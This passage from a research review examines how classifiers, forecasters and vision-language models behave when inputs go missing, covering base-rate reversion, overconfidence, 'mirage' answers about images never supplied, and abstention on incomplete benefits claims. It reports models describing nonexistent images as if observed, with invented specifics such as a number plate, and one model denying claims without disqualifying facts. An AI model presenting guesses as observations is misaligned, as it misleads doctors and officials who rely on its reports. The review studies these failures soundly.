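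Reversion also has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered handwritten digits to fool a classifier, its features grew instead of shrinking, and its predictions moved away from the constant. A network that estimated age from photographs of faces reverted when they blurred the images, but not when they added scattered bright and dark pixels. It predicted higher ages for the noisier images, and Kang and colleagues suspect it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

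None of these experiments deleted an input and left the rest intact, so applying their results to missing inputs is an extrapolation. Networks appear to revert to the base rate more when an input is less familiar, which can differ from how much information has been lost. A pencil sketch of a dog looks unlike a photograph, but a person can still recognize the dog, so a network that falls back on the base rate is too indecisive. A patient record with one gap filled by the mean may look ordinary, in which case there is little reason to expect the network to revert.

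What the constant *means* depends on how the network was trained, and Kang and colleagues used this to make a network cautious. They trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action: +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any particular class is

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$$

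so a network that reverts to the average rewards will abstain. An ordinary classifier reverts to the base rate of the classes, and since abstaining is never the correct label in its training data, it keeps naming a class. On four image datasets, the reward-predicting network abstained more often as the images became less familiar, and the ordinary classifier almost never did. Both earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the gap between them widened as the shift grew. Kang and colleagues did not claim to have the best method for abstaining.

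Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) accept the reversion finding in *Exactness at Inference*, but argue that a constant prediction is in some respect more dangerous than an absurd one, because a plausible, middling number arouses less suspicion. If a risk model returned 10% for every patient during a scanner failure, the fault might go unnoticed for some time. This argument depends on how people react, and the paper offers no evidence from users. It also applies only when the observed inputs are still informative.

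### Confidence that survives the loss

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved the best-known result in the opposite direction. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If someone multiplies an input $x$ by a larger and larger number $\alpha$, the result eventually stays in one region for good. From then on the logits change in proportion to $\alpha$, and so do the gaps between them. For almost every $x$, then,

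$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \; \max_k \; \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

provided that no two classes have identical linear parts in any region. With two classes, a gap of 1 between the logits means 73% confidence, and a gap of 5 means 99.3%. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, because dividing the logits by a fixed number only means that the input has to go further out before the confidence reaches a given level.

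The fill value of −9 in the two-test example is a small case of the same effect. But most fill values do not move an input far from the training data. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. In tables of measurements, developers often rescale each input so that its mean is zero, and filling gaps with the mean then makes the input smaller. The theorem therefore matters mainly for extreme codes and for broken sensors that report absurd values. Networks whose units respond only near learned centres, like the Gaussian units that Ahmad and Tresp used, can behave differently. Hein and colleagues proved that the predictions of one such type of network approach uniform far from the training data.

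Newer activation functions do not remove the problem. Rocha and colleagues trained a small network with GELU units, which are common in transformers, to compute $x^2$ for inputs between −3 and 3. At 200 and −200 it returned about 1,100 and 1,180, but the correct answer for both is 40,000. The outputs kept growing in both directions, as they did in 14 of 15 networks of different sizes. Softmax probabilities cannot diverge like this, as Rocha and colleagues note, but Hein's theorem shows that diverging logits drive the largest probability to 1, so a softmax alone does not solve the problem.

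A model can also stay confident when nothing in its input is extreme and most of the input is gone. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested models on three tasks: answering a question about a passage, answering a question about a picture, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept the passage, picture or first sentence intact and repeatedly deleted whichever word in the question or second sentence mattered least to the model's prediction. They stopped when any further deletion would change the answer. On average, about two words were left.

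According to the passage in one example, Tesla had spent an investor's money on his Colorado Springs experiments. The model's confidence in this answer was 0.78 given the full question and 0.91 given only the word "did". Another passage gave the practice grounds of two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, and the question asked where the Broncos had practised. Without the word "Broncos", the question could refer to either team, so the reference prediction is roughly an even split between the two grounds. The model still predicted the Broncos' ground, with about 0.9 confidence in the answer's start and end positions in the passage.

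When the inputs were shortened, people's score on the passages fell from 81 to 32, and their accuracy on the pictures fell from 76% to 41%. The models' accuracy could not fall, because Feng and colleagues used only cases the models had got right and deleted only words whose removal left the answer unchanged. It is fairer to criticize the models' confidence, which dropped slightly on two tasks and rose on the questions about pictures. Vision-language models can also answer confidently when the picture is missing, as the next section describes.

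Feng and colleagues explain the result by the training objective, which never asked the models to lower their confidence on such fragments. They then fine-tuned the models to maximize

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) \; + \; \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(y \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

where $x$ is a normal input with the true answer $y$, $\tilde{x}$ is a shortened input, $H$ is the entropy and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two goals. Accuracy on normal inputs barely changed. The shortest question that preserved the answer about a passage grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words on average, and on the other two tasks the gain was less than one word.

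The entropy term pushes predictions toward uniform, which is not always right. On the sentence task, people who read the shortened inputs gave the correct label for 28% of the pairs where the second sentence followed, 53% of the neutral pairs and 61% of the contradictions. The average is 47%, compared with 33% for guessing without reading. The fragments still contained some evidence, possibly because the search had kept the words that supported the right label, and a uniform prediction ignores that evidence.

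In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), Carter, Jain and colleagues ran a similar experiment on small photographs from ten classes. They kept the 5% of pixels that best preserved each network's answer, about 51 out of 1,024, and replaced the others with the average pixel value. The networks classified these reduced images as accurately as the full photographs. On average, they were also 1 to 4 percentage points more confident, depending on the network.

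Carter and colleagues also report the main evidence against reading this as severe overconfidence. When they trained new networks on the remnants alone, those networks were nearly as accurate on remnants of unseen photographs as ordinary networks are on full photographs. The pixels therefore carry a real statistical signal, even though people see nothing in them. One network classified 94.8% of its own remnants correctly, so a confidence of about 95% on such inputs would be well calibrated.

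However, three other networks classified the same reduced images correctly only 26 to 29% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The search chose the pixels using the whole photograph, so their positions may reveal the network's original classification. A broken camera does not select pixels this way, and Carter and colleagues found that random sets of the same size were much less predictive.

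A signal that is predictive in the training data can also stop working elsewhere. In one cited case, a skin-cancer classifier relied on rulers in the images, which dermatologists had included when they already suspected cancer. If the rest of the image is missing, a ruler justifies some confidence in a cancer prediction at the clinic that supplied the training data, but none at a clinic that photographs every mole with a ruler.

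More recently, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, reported that image classifiers keep using visual cues after the cues are removed. Their experiment differs from the others because the network first receives the whole image. The cue might be a water background that usually accompanies a certain kind of bird. They ran the network once with the cue and once without it. Then, at one layer at a time, they replaced the internal values at the cue's location with those from the cue-free run, and computed what share of the cue's effect on the predicted class's logit $z_c$ this undid:

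$$W_l = \frac{z_c(\text{original}) - z_c(\text{values replaced at layer } l)}{z_c(\text{original}) - z_c(\text{cue-free image})}$$

In 86 to 93% of cases, depending on the network and dataset, the replacement had little effect beyond a certain depth, typically about 60% of the way through the network. By then, information from the cue had spread to other locations. Replacing the cue's pixels at the input produces the cue-free image, so $W$ is 1 there by definition. The finding therefore gives no reason to think that a network relies on a cue it never received. It matters for systems that discard part of their data midway, for example when a fault is detected after processing has begun.

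In another comparison, closer to ordinary missing inputs, Wang and Lu edited the cue out of the image before the network received it, and 36 to 41% of the distance to the cue-free prediction remained. They attribute this to the difference between removing a cue and undoing its accumulated influence, but a cue removed before processing has no accumulated influence to undo. A more likely explanation is that the edited area had features of its own, which would make this another effect of the fill value.

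### Drift toward the wrong classes

The flatworm that a convolutional network labelled a crossword came from an experiment in which Jain and colleagues removed square patches from 10,000 photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. They painted the patches black for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and dropped the corresponding tokens for a vision transformer of similar size. With half the patches removed at random, ResNet-50's answers shifted toward a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the transformer's answers stayed spread over the classes roughly as before.

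A shift in the top answers is not a mistake in itself. The averaging rule requires the average probabilities to stay the same, not the top answers, and even a perfect predictor would name the same class every time if it had only base rates to go on. The evidence of a mistake is in which classes the convolutional network chose, such as crossword, which a photograph with black squares scattered across it resembles. Its answers also changed quickly when Jain and colleagues removed the least important patches first. By the time a quarter of the image was gone, the new answers were mostly unrelated in meaning to the original ones, whereas the transformer's were still related.

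The shape of the gaps matters as well as their colour. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that randomly scattered gaps can change a classifier's prediction more than orderly ones, because the gaps form a pattern of their own. Removing pixels at random then adds misleading information as well as removing real information.

Missingness bias also distorts explanations of what a network has learned. LIME, a widely used method, switches off regions of an image and records how the prediction changes. Jain and colleagues repeated this with eight fill colours and found that the regions LIME picked for the convolutional network agreed across colours hardly better than random choices. An engineer using LIME to find which missing regions a network can tolerate could get a different answer for each colour.

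Jain and colleagues' main comparison changes both the type of network and the way patches are removed. In another experiment, which helps separate the two effects, they retrained the convolutional network with half the patches blacked out. It then kept its original answers far more often as patches disappeared, while similar retraining made little difference to the transformer. So the bias isn't inevitable in convolutional networks. Jain and colleagues counted labels rather than probabilities, so their results don't show how much probability the networks gave to wrong answers.

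*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) states that dropping tokens causes no missingness bias at all. It adds no new test and cites the 2022 experiments, from which Jain and colleagues claimed only a substantial reduction. Some bias may well remain, because an image with half its tokens gone is still unlike anything a transformer received in ordinary training. Recent work with XGBoost provides better evidence. The model had trouble with its built-in handling of missing values, which shows that missingness bias extends beyond images and that accepting missing inputs directly does not always cure it. A later section describes MCal, a correction for this bias.

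### When error rises and measured uncertainty falls

The clearest recent warning comes from Subramanian (2026), *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation*, which tested several networks that forecast how people walk. The data were 18 force signals from sensors under the feet of 165 people, 93 of whom had Parkinson's disease. The networks used 1.28 seconds of these signals to predict a 0.32-second stretch that began shortly afterwards. Subramanian tested them on people who were not in the training data, first with complete signals and then with parts of the signals replaced by the training mean.

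He measured uncertainty with *Monte Carlo dropout*. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and this method keeps doing so during prediction. He ran the network eight times on each input and used the variance of its outputs as the measure of uncertainty. These are the results for a transformer. Always predicting the training average would give an error of roughly 1.

| Input | Error | Dropout variance |
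|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.179 | 0.0295 |
| Half the time window masked | 0.608 | 0.0136 |
| Half the signals removed | 0.652 | 0.0119 |

The error more than tripled while the measured uncertainty fell by more than half. With three quarters of the signals removed, the variance dropped further, to 0.0081. A recurrent network (one that processes the signal step by step) showed the same mismatch. Subramanian chose the gaps without regard to the data. Removing inputs that way cannot reduce the true uncertainty on average, so the fall must come from the way uncertainty was measured.

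A simple calculation suggests how. If an output is a weighted sum of hidden units with values $h_i$ and weights $w_i$, and each unit has a probability $p$ of being switched off, the variance from dropout is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{p}{1-p} \sum_i w_i^2 h_i^2$$

Units with values near zero add almost nothing to the variance, since switching them off barely changes the output. When the inputs are scaled to have a mean of zero, filling a gap with the mean gives the network an input of zero. Suppose ten units each contribute 0.3 to the output, and each is switched off with probability $p$ = 0.1. With the usual scaling-up of the units that stay on, the variance is 0.1. If missing inputs make half of the units drop to zero, the variance falls to 0.05, even though the network now has less information about what comes next.

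In the simplest case, where each hidden unit depends on one input and a filled input contributes nothing, removing half the inputs would leave 50% of the variance, and removing three quarters would leave 25%. The transformer kept 46% with half the window masked, 40% with half the signals removed and 27% with three quarters removed. The match is suggestive but may be a coincidence, because real transformers mix their inputs and usually rescale their hidden values at every layer. Replacing a signal with its mean also turns it into a flat line, which may make the predictions of different versions of the network more alike. Subramanian did not test either explanation.

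Dropout variance was also a weak measure on complete signals, where its correlation with the transformer's actual error was only about 0.08. When Subramanian had the transformer skip the half of its forecasts with the highest dropout variance, the error on the rest rose slightly, from 0.179 to 0.182. In principle, dropout variance captures epistemic uncertainty, but a missing signal mostly adds a different kind. Subramanian presents the result as a failure of this measure on one dataset with artificial gaps, and does not extend it to other ways of estimating uncertainty.

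### What decides which pattern appears

The best-supported factor in how a network responds to missing inputs is whether its training included similar gaps. Retraining with blacked-out patches greatly reduced the convolutional network's tendency to change its answers, and fine-tuning on shortened inputs made confident answers to one-word questions less common. Both experiments compared networks of the same type that were trained differently, so the training very likely caused these changes.

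The fill value also matters. Changing it alone moved the two-test network's output for the same patient from 50% to nearly 0%, and the LIME experiment found a comparable sensitivity to colour in a large network. It seems reasonable to expect that extreme codes produce near-certainty, visible shapes push the output toward classes that look like them, and mean values produce a weaker but ordinary-looking signal. This is a conjecture about networks in general, though, because no study here compared all three kinds on the same network.

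The way inputs are chosen for removal affects how alarming the results look. Feng et al. and Carter et al. searched for deletions that preserved the network's answer, so they found cases where the network stayed confident. A failed sensor removes inputs without regard to the answer, so confidence will probably fall further. The experiments show that networks can stay confident after losing inputs, but not how often this would happen in a hospital or a car.

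Whether a network looks cautious or certain as its signal fades probably depends on what it outputs. In a classifier, as features shrink toward zero, the output depends mostly on the biases, and confidence usually falls toward the base rate. In a network that predicts a variance, the same shrinkage can raise the predicted variance. But a forecaster whose uncertainty is measured by dropout variance may look more certain, because dropout has less signal to disturb. If so, the mechanism that Kang and colleagues described could make one system look appropriately cautious and another dangerously overconfident. Nobody has yet tested this by giving the same network both kinds of output and removing the same inputs.

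Architecture is the least settled factor. Rocha and colleagues expect bounded outputs, layers that rescale the features, and inputs with many dimensions to favour reversion to a constant, which would explain why only some networks' predictions run away. They measured small networks with a single input and no rescaling layers, so their results show that predictions can run away but not what prevents it. Kang and colleagues found reversion both with and without rescaling layers, which suggests that reversion does not require them.

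## Language and vision-language models asked without the evidence

The networks in the last section could respond to a missing input only by changing the numbers they output. A vision-language model has more options because it answers questions about images in ordinary text. Suppose a doctor asks "Where is the fracture in this wrist X-ray?" and the image fails to upload. The wording suggests that there is a fracture, and the model's training text contains plenty about which wrist bones usually break, so the model can answer correctly without the image. The question is therefore an observed input, and the reference prediction is the probability of each answer given the question alone.

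A vision-language model can write that the image is missing, which an ordinary classifier cannot do. Its caution can appear in the probabilities it gives to possible answers, in a confidence score it writes out, or in the wording of its answer, and these may not agree.

Training gives a model little reason to notice that an image is absent. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it. Their average training losses differ by

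$$I(A; V \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V)$$

where $A$ is the answer, $V$ the image and $Q$ the question. This is the average entropy that the image removes once the question is known, the same measure by which test B was worth 0.06 bits to a doctor who already had test A. If the wording nearly determines the answer, the difference is close to zero and training barely favours the model that looks at the image. Ahmed and colleagues add that ordinary training data contain no questions with absent or mismatched images.

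### Describing images that nobody supplied

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked commercial models 200 questions about images without attaching the images. The models included versions of GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the questions covered 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, number plates and circuit diagrams. They call an answer a *mirage* if it describes a non-existent image without expressing uncertainty or acknowledging that the image is missing. Averaged over the categories, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time.

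Some answers were very specific. Gemini-3-Pro gave a Texas number plate and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, both citing anatomical details. The number plate is the clearest confident error, because the question contains almost no information about it and the reference prediction is spread over millions of possible plates.

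The 60% figure depends on how Asadi and colleagues counted mirages and on the prompt they used. They had GPT-5 check whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and they counted every other response as a mirage, even if it described nothing. When they told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most models' mirage rates rose to between 90% and 100%. The models detected the missing image more often in the companies' own chat interfaces, but this advantage disappeared when the prompt included the line "Number of attachments: 1". That false line partly explains the errors, although software could plausibly produce it after a failed upload. All these models date from 2025, and their successors may have different rates.

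Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis from images that did not exist, 200 times for each of five image types, including heart traces, brain scans and photographs of moles. "Normal" and responses without a diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Heart attacks and melanomas were common. Asadi and colleagues call this a bias toward disease. Whether it is one depends on which group the results are compared with, because people who ask for a diagnosis of a mole are more likely to have melanoma than people in general. Ahmed and colleagues point out that people tend to collect images that show something noteworthy, so the images in training collections may show even more disease.

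Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model behaves as if it filled in the image from the question:

$$p(a \mid q, \text{no image}) = \int p(a \mid q, v)\, \hat{p}(v \mid q)\, dv \approx p(a \mid q, v^{*})$$

Here $\hat{p}(v \mid q)$ is the distribution of images for question $q$, estimated from the training data, and $v^{*}$ is the most likely image. The integral is the averaging rule from earlier, and it would give the reference prediction if the training images resembled those in the hospital. The approximation on the right replaces the average with a single filled-in image, the mistake that made Ahmad and Tresp's network nearly certain of class 2.

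This mechanism is an assumption that Ahmed and colleagues did not test directly. Gemini-3-Pro's varied diagnoses fit a slightly different account, in which the model settles on one plausible image in each run and reports on it. The answers varied over 200 runs, as they should when the image is missing, but a user sees only one, worded as an observation. If this account is right, asking the same question several times would reveal uncertainty that a single answer hides.

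Open models have the same problem. Ahmed and colleagues tested ten of them, some in several versions, with a black image, a wrong image from the same field or a wrong image from another field. Before any corrective training, the models gave mirage answers in 45% to 88% of these cases. A wrong image from the same field could be another patient's scan, and an answer based on it would look normal to the doctor.

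### How much the wording gives away

To measure how well models do without images, Asadi and colleagues define the *mirage score*:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

They computed it for Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six standard benchmarks. Three were general (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three were medical or biological (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). They report average scores of 70 to 80% per model and 60 to 99% per benchmark, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end. For three of the benchmarks they also give the number of questions that three of the models answered correctly without images, from which these scores follow:

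| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy without images | Accuracy with images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 44% | 62% | 71% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 45% | 64% | 71% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 32% | 69% | 47% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 44% | 66% | 67% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49% | 66% | 75% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 38% | 78% | 49% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 48% | 76% | 63% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50% | 68% | 73% |
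| | Gemini-3-Pro | 45% | 81% | 55% |

Asadi and colleagues state that, for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. This does not hold for Gemini-3-Pro in their own counts. It scored 32% on MicroVQA without images and gained 37 percentage points with them, and it scored 38% on MedXpertQA-MM without images and gained 40 points. Its mirage scores are also well below those of the older Gemini-2.5-Pro on all three benchmarks.

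Guessing alone can produce a high mirage score when questions have few possible answers. The VQA-RAD questions are yes-or-no, so a model that is right 75% of the time with images would score 67% by guessing at random without them. MicroVQA has five options, and random guessing would give GPT-5.1 a score of 33%, so its actual 71% shows that the wording helps. Similar caution applies to Ahmed and colleagues' finding that at least one of five commercial models was right without the image on 46% of their questions. If the five models' successes were independent, each would need to be right only 12% of the time to produce that figure.

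Asadi and colleagues gave the clearest demonstration of how much wording can reveal. They trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it beat the large multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had presumably learned how the benchmark's writers phrase questions and wrong options. Such patterns help predict answers on the benchmark, as the rulers helped predict diagnoses in the skin-cancer photographs, but they would be useless for a new patient whose doctor phrases questions differently.

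Asadi and colleagues therefore propose deleting every question that any of the models under comparison can answer without its image. This left about a quarter of each benchmark. On the 240 remaining MicroVQA questions, the three models scored between 15% and 23% with images, compared with 20% for random guessing. Some of this drop comes from the selection, because the filter removes questions whose wording points to the right answer and keeps those whose wording misleads. Even a model that combined wording and image perfectly would probably do worse on the remaining questions.

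### Signs of a mirage inside the model

If a model's internal state revealed that it was answering without using the image, software could intercept the answer. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for such a sign in two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They applied *probes*, simple classifiers trained on the values inside a network, to answers given with the image present to find out whether the model was relying on it.

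To obtain labels, they ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the response with the image "mirage-like" if the response without it gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model without the image wrote that it could not answer. They also rephrased each question four times and looked for pairs with the same image but different labels, so that the probe could not rely on the topic alone.

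A linear probe trained on these pairs was right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen on VQA-RAD, where chance is 50%. On the other two benchmarks it scored between 57% and 68%. A basic text classifier given only the words of the response scored 62% and 59% on VQA-RAD, so the internal values there contain information beyond what the classifier found in the words. On MedXpertQA, the probe beat the text classifier by about one percentage point for Ovis.

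Another probe reached 97% and 96% on VQA-RAD by using the difference between the model's internal values with and without the image. It needs a second run without the image, and Ben-Levi and colleagues also used such a run to produce the labels. Its accuracy may therefore largely reflect that comparison, and anyone who can run the model twice could simply compare the two answers.

The method can also mislabel answers that are based on the image. A model that examines an X-ray and finds exactly what the question suggested will give the same answer with and without the image, and the method labels this "mirage-like". With yes-or-no questions, some answers will also match by chance.

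Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In one, the model ignores the image and answers from the text. In the other, it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. Their main evidence is that, compared with the bare prompt "What is the answer?", the question text made Ovis less likely, on average, to give the right answer on VQA-RAD but more likely on the other two benchmarks. They present the distinction as a hypothesis because they did not test it by intervening on the model's internal values.

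### Stated confidence when the reasoning is hidden

A user can also ask a model to rate its own confidence. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) investigated what such ratings depend on. Their models described an image, reasoned about it, gave an answer and then rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Before the rating, the researchers hid 25%, 50%, 75% or all of this written trace by blocking the model's attention to it. The image and the question stayed available, so the experiment removed the model's own reasoning but not the outside evidence.

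In a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a version of it with extra training in calibration, confidence fell modestly until 75% of the trace was hidden, then rose when all of it was. Yang and colleagues had expected a steady decline, and conclude that the models hardly use their reasoning when rating their confidence.

But probability theory does not require a steady decline in confidence. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and its reasoning shows that half of its answers have a 95% chance of being right and the other half 65%. Without the reasoning, the right confidence is 80% for every answer. The ratings become less informative, but their average stays the same, as the averaging rule requires. Across ten benchmarks, hiding the whole trace lowered the average confidence of the ordinary four-billion-parameter model by 4 points out of 100 and that of the eight-billion-parameter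 model by 8. Average confidence rose only in the versions with calibration training, by 1 and 2 points respectively, and a change this close to zero is compatible with good calibration.

The dip at partial masking is harder to justify. It may occur because a trace with scattered words missing is an unfamiliar input, like a photograph covered with black squares, and hiding the whole trace removes that pattern. Yang and colleagues did not test this.

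Their other experiments support their conclusion better. When they replaced a correct description, line of reasoning or answer with one containing a planted error, average confidence fell by only 5 to 8 points. Confidence also did not fall systematically after the model had written "wait" or "let me recheck". Calibration training cut the smaller model's ECE from 0.43 to 0.12 but did not make it more sensitive to planted errors. Stated confidence can therefore match a model's success rate over many questions and still barely fall when there is a mistake in a particular case. These results come from models with at most eight billion parameters, tested mostly on mathematical problems.

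### Case files with facts missing

In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) studied claims for unemployment benefits in Colorado, where the law lists the facts an official must establish before deciding. With the state's labour department, they wrote 250 questions, most about individual claims. In 139 of the questions, they withheld one to four necessary facts, so that the right answer was "inconclusive". Every system received the relevant law and official guidance.

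The first prompt asked for a "clear determination" and did not mention that a case could be inconclusive. The second told the models to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing and to name the missing facts. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| System | Complete cases, first prompt | Incomplete cases, first prompt | Complete cases, second prompt | Incomplete cases, second prompt |
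|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | not given | not given |

With the first prompt, GPT 5.2 recognized 70% of the cases with four facts missing as incomplete, but only 30% of incomplete cases overall. Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM recognized 7% of the cases with one fact missing. Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits outright in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases (68%), although none of them contained a fact that would disqualify the claimant.

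These are serious errors, but the first prompt pushes the models toward a decision. GPT 5.2's improvement from 30% to 90% shows that it could often detect the gaps when the prompt allowed it to report them. It also began to withhold decisions in complete cases, where its accuracy fell by 17 points. Sonnet 4.5 improved on both kinds of case but still missed more than half of the gaps.

Overall accuracy can be misleading here because a program that always answered "inconclusive" would be right on 56% of the questions, more than any of the four systems achieved with the first prompt. Afane and colleagues cite a study in which real officials sought more facts in 87% of claims. If all of those requests were justified, the same program would be right on 87% of the claims.

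Afane and colleagues also developed a method, SPEC, that makes the model list the legal requirements, compare each with the case and review the result before deciding. Built on Sonnet 4.5, it scored 89% on both complete and incomplete cases. The checklist suits a benchmark whose makers created gaps by deleting required facts. The researchers acknowledge that real files are messier, with conflicting accounts and facts whose relevance is disputed.

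*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models decline unanswerable questions. It found that extra training in reasoning made models worse at declining and that larger models were no better. A related benchmark, *QuestBench* (2025), gave models logic and mathematics problems with a missing piece of information. Models that could solve the complete versions picked the right clarifying question only 40 to 50% of the time.

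More recent results suggest that larger models can be either more or less likely to abstain when evidence is missing. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) asked models to check 300 public claims using only passages written for other claims, with "not enough information" as a permitted verdict. A Qwen 3.5 model with 9 billion parameters still decided 43 of the claims, and one with 27 billion decided 21. Earlier work on question answering, reviewed in the same paper, found the opposite. Large models tended to give wrong answers when the context was insufficient, while small ones more often abstained.

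The larger Qwen model was more reluctant to decide than the smaller one both with and without the proper evidence, much as GPT 5.2 became with the second prompt. When Pavlíček and colleagues supplied the proper evidence, the larger model answered "not enough information" for 151 claims, compared with 93 for the smaller model, and got 156 verdicts right, compared with 186. Its refusals when evidence was missing therefore don't simply show that it was better at recognizing the gap. It is hard to interpret a model's refusals on incomplete cases without knowing how often it also refuses when the evidence is complete.

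### When "inconclusive" is an allowed answer

In the benefits benchmark, "inconclusive" means that the case file lacks at least one fact the law requires. This answer follows from the observed inputs, the law and the file, so a good model should be confident in it. If the model assigns 95% to "inconclusive", 3% to "eligible" and 2% to "ineligible", its entropy is only 0.33 bits, even though the outcome of the claim is very uncertain.

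A file can be conclusive even when some facts are missing. If a claimant must meet five requirements and the file shows that she fails one, the facts about the other four cannot change the result. A file is inconclusive only if different values of the missing facts would lead to different decisions. The models in *ClinDet-Bench* often got this wrong.

"Inconclusive" can also refer to the act of postponing a decision in order to gather more facts. The right choice then depends on the losses involved. Suppose a claimant qualifies only if she meets every requirement, and each missing fact has an independent 90% chance of being in her favour. A wrongful denial carries a loss of 10 units, a wrongful approval a loss of 5, and gathering facts a loss of 1.

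| Facts missing | Probability that she qualifies | Expected cost of approving | Expected cost of denying | Cost of gathering facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 9.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 8.10 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 1.36 | 7.29 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.72 | 6.56 | 1 |

On these invented numbers, approving is the best choice when one or two facts are missing, and deferring to gather more facts is better when three or four are missing. It therefore makes sense to defer more often as more facts go missing, as GPT 5.2 did, but denial is always the worst choice. Sonnet 4.5's denials would make sense only if most claimants failed the missing requirements or if wrongful denials did very little harm.

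The law can override such a calculation. Afane and colleagues argue that deferring is a procedural requirement when evidence is insufficient, so an official can't skip a missing fact even when the chance of qualifying is 90%. A doctor usually has no such rule and may have to treat a patient before all the results are in. If she were told only "inconclusive", she would lose the 50% probability that a positive test A still supports.

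### Guessing from the question and claiming to have seen the evidence

If a question alone makes one answer 80% likely, a model that gives that answer with 80% confidence is using its observed inputs correctly, even if it did not receive the image the question is about. Asadi and colleagues write that a well-grounded model should instead refuse and ask for the missing data. But the prompts in the mirage-score experiments left little room for refusal, because they instructed the models to pick one of the options or give a very short answer. High accuracy without images is a problem for the benchmark, but on its own it is not evidence that the model made a false claim.

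Answers based on prior knowledge can be fairly accurate. When Pavlíček and colleagues withheld the evidence, 27 of the smaller model's 43 verdicts matched the fact-checkers', as did 17 of the larger model's 21. Some of the unrelated passages may have helped by chance, so prior knowledge may not explain all of these matches.

The number plate and the kidney slide are different because the models presented a guess as an observation, which can do harm even when the guess is right. Suppose that, for the earlier patient with a positive test A, test B is an image that failed to upload. The right probability of disease is 50%. A model given the positive result from A guesses that B is positive too, which is true for half of such patients, and writes that the image shows a positive result. The doctor combines this with test A and arrives at 80%. The model's report added no information, so she has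 counted test A twice. If the model had written "the image is missing; from test A alone, the probability is about 50%", she would have had the best available estimate and a reason to find the image.

The danger remains even when a model has to support its answer with a quotation. Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a procedure in which several copies of a model propose and check quotations. With the real evidence withheld, the procedure rejected the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, citing a genuine quotation about a prank website called React 365 from a passage about an unrelated story.

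Asking a model to acknowledge that evidence is missing and still make its best guess may lower its accuracy. Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to guess and give its reason. Its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks than when it received the same questions, also without images, but with no notice that they were missing. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse with the notice in 23 of 30 subject categories, better in 5 and equally well in 2. In principle the notice should make no difference, because the wording of the question supports the same answer either way.

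Asadi and colleagues infer that the model has two modes, a cautious one for guessing and one that exploits hidden patterns in the questions. The added sentence may also make the prompt look less like the benchmark questions in the model's training data. Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images rose when the prompt named the benchmark, which fits this explanation. If so, part of the accuracy that GPT-5.1 lost came from familiarity with the test, which would be of no use in a hospital.

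## How to test a model by removing its inputs step by step

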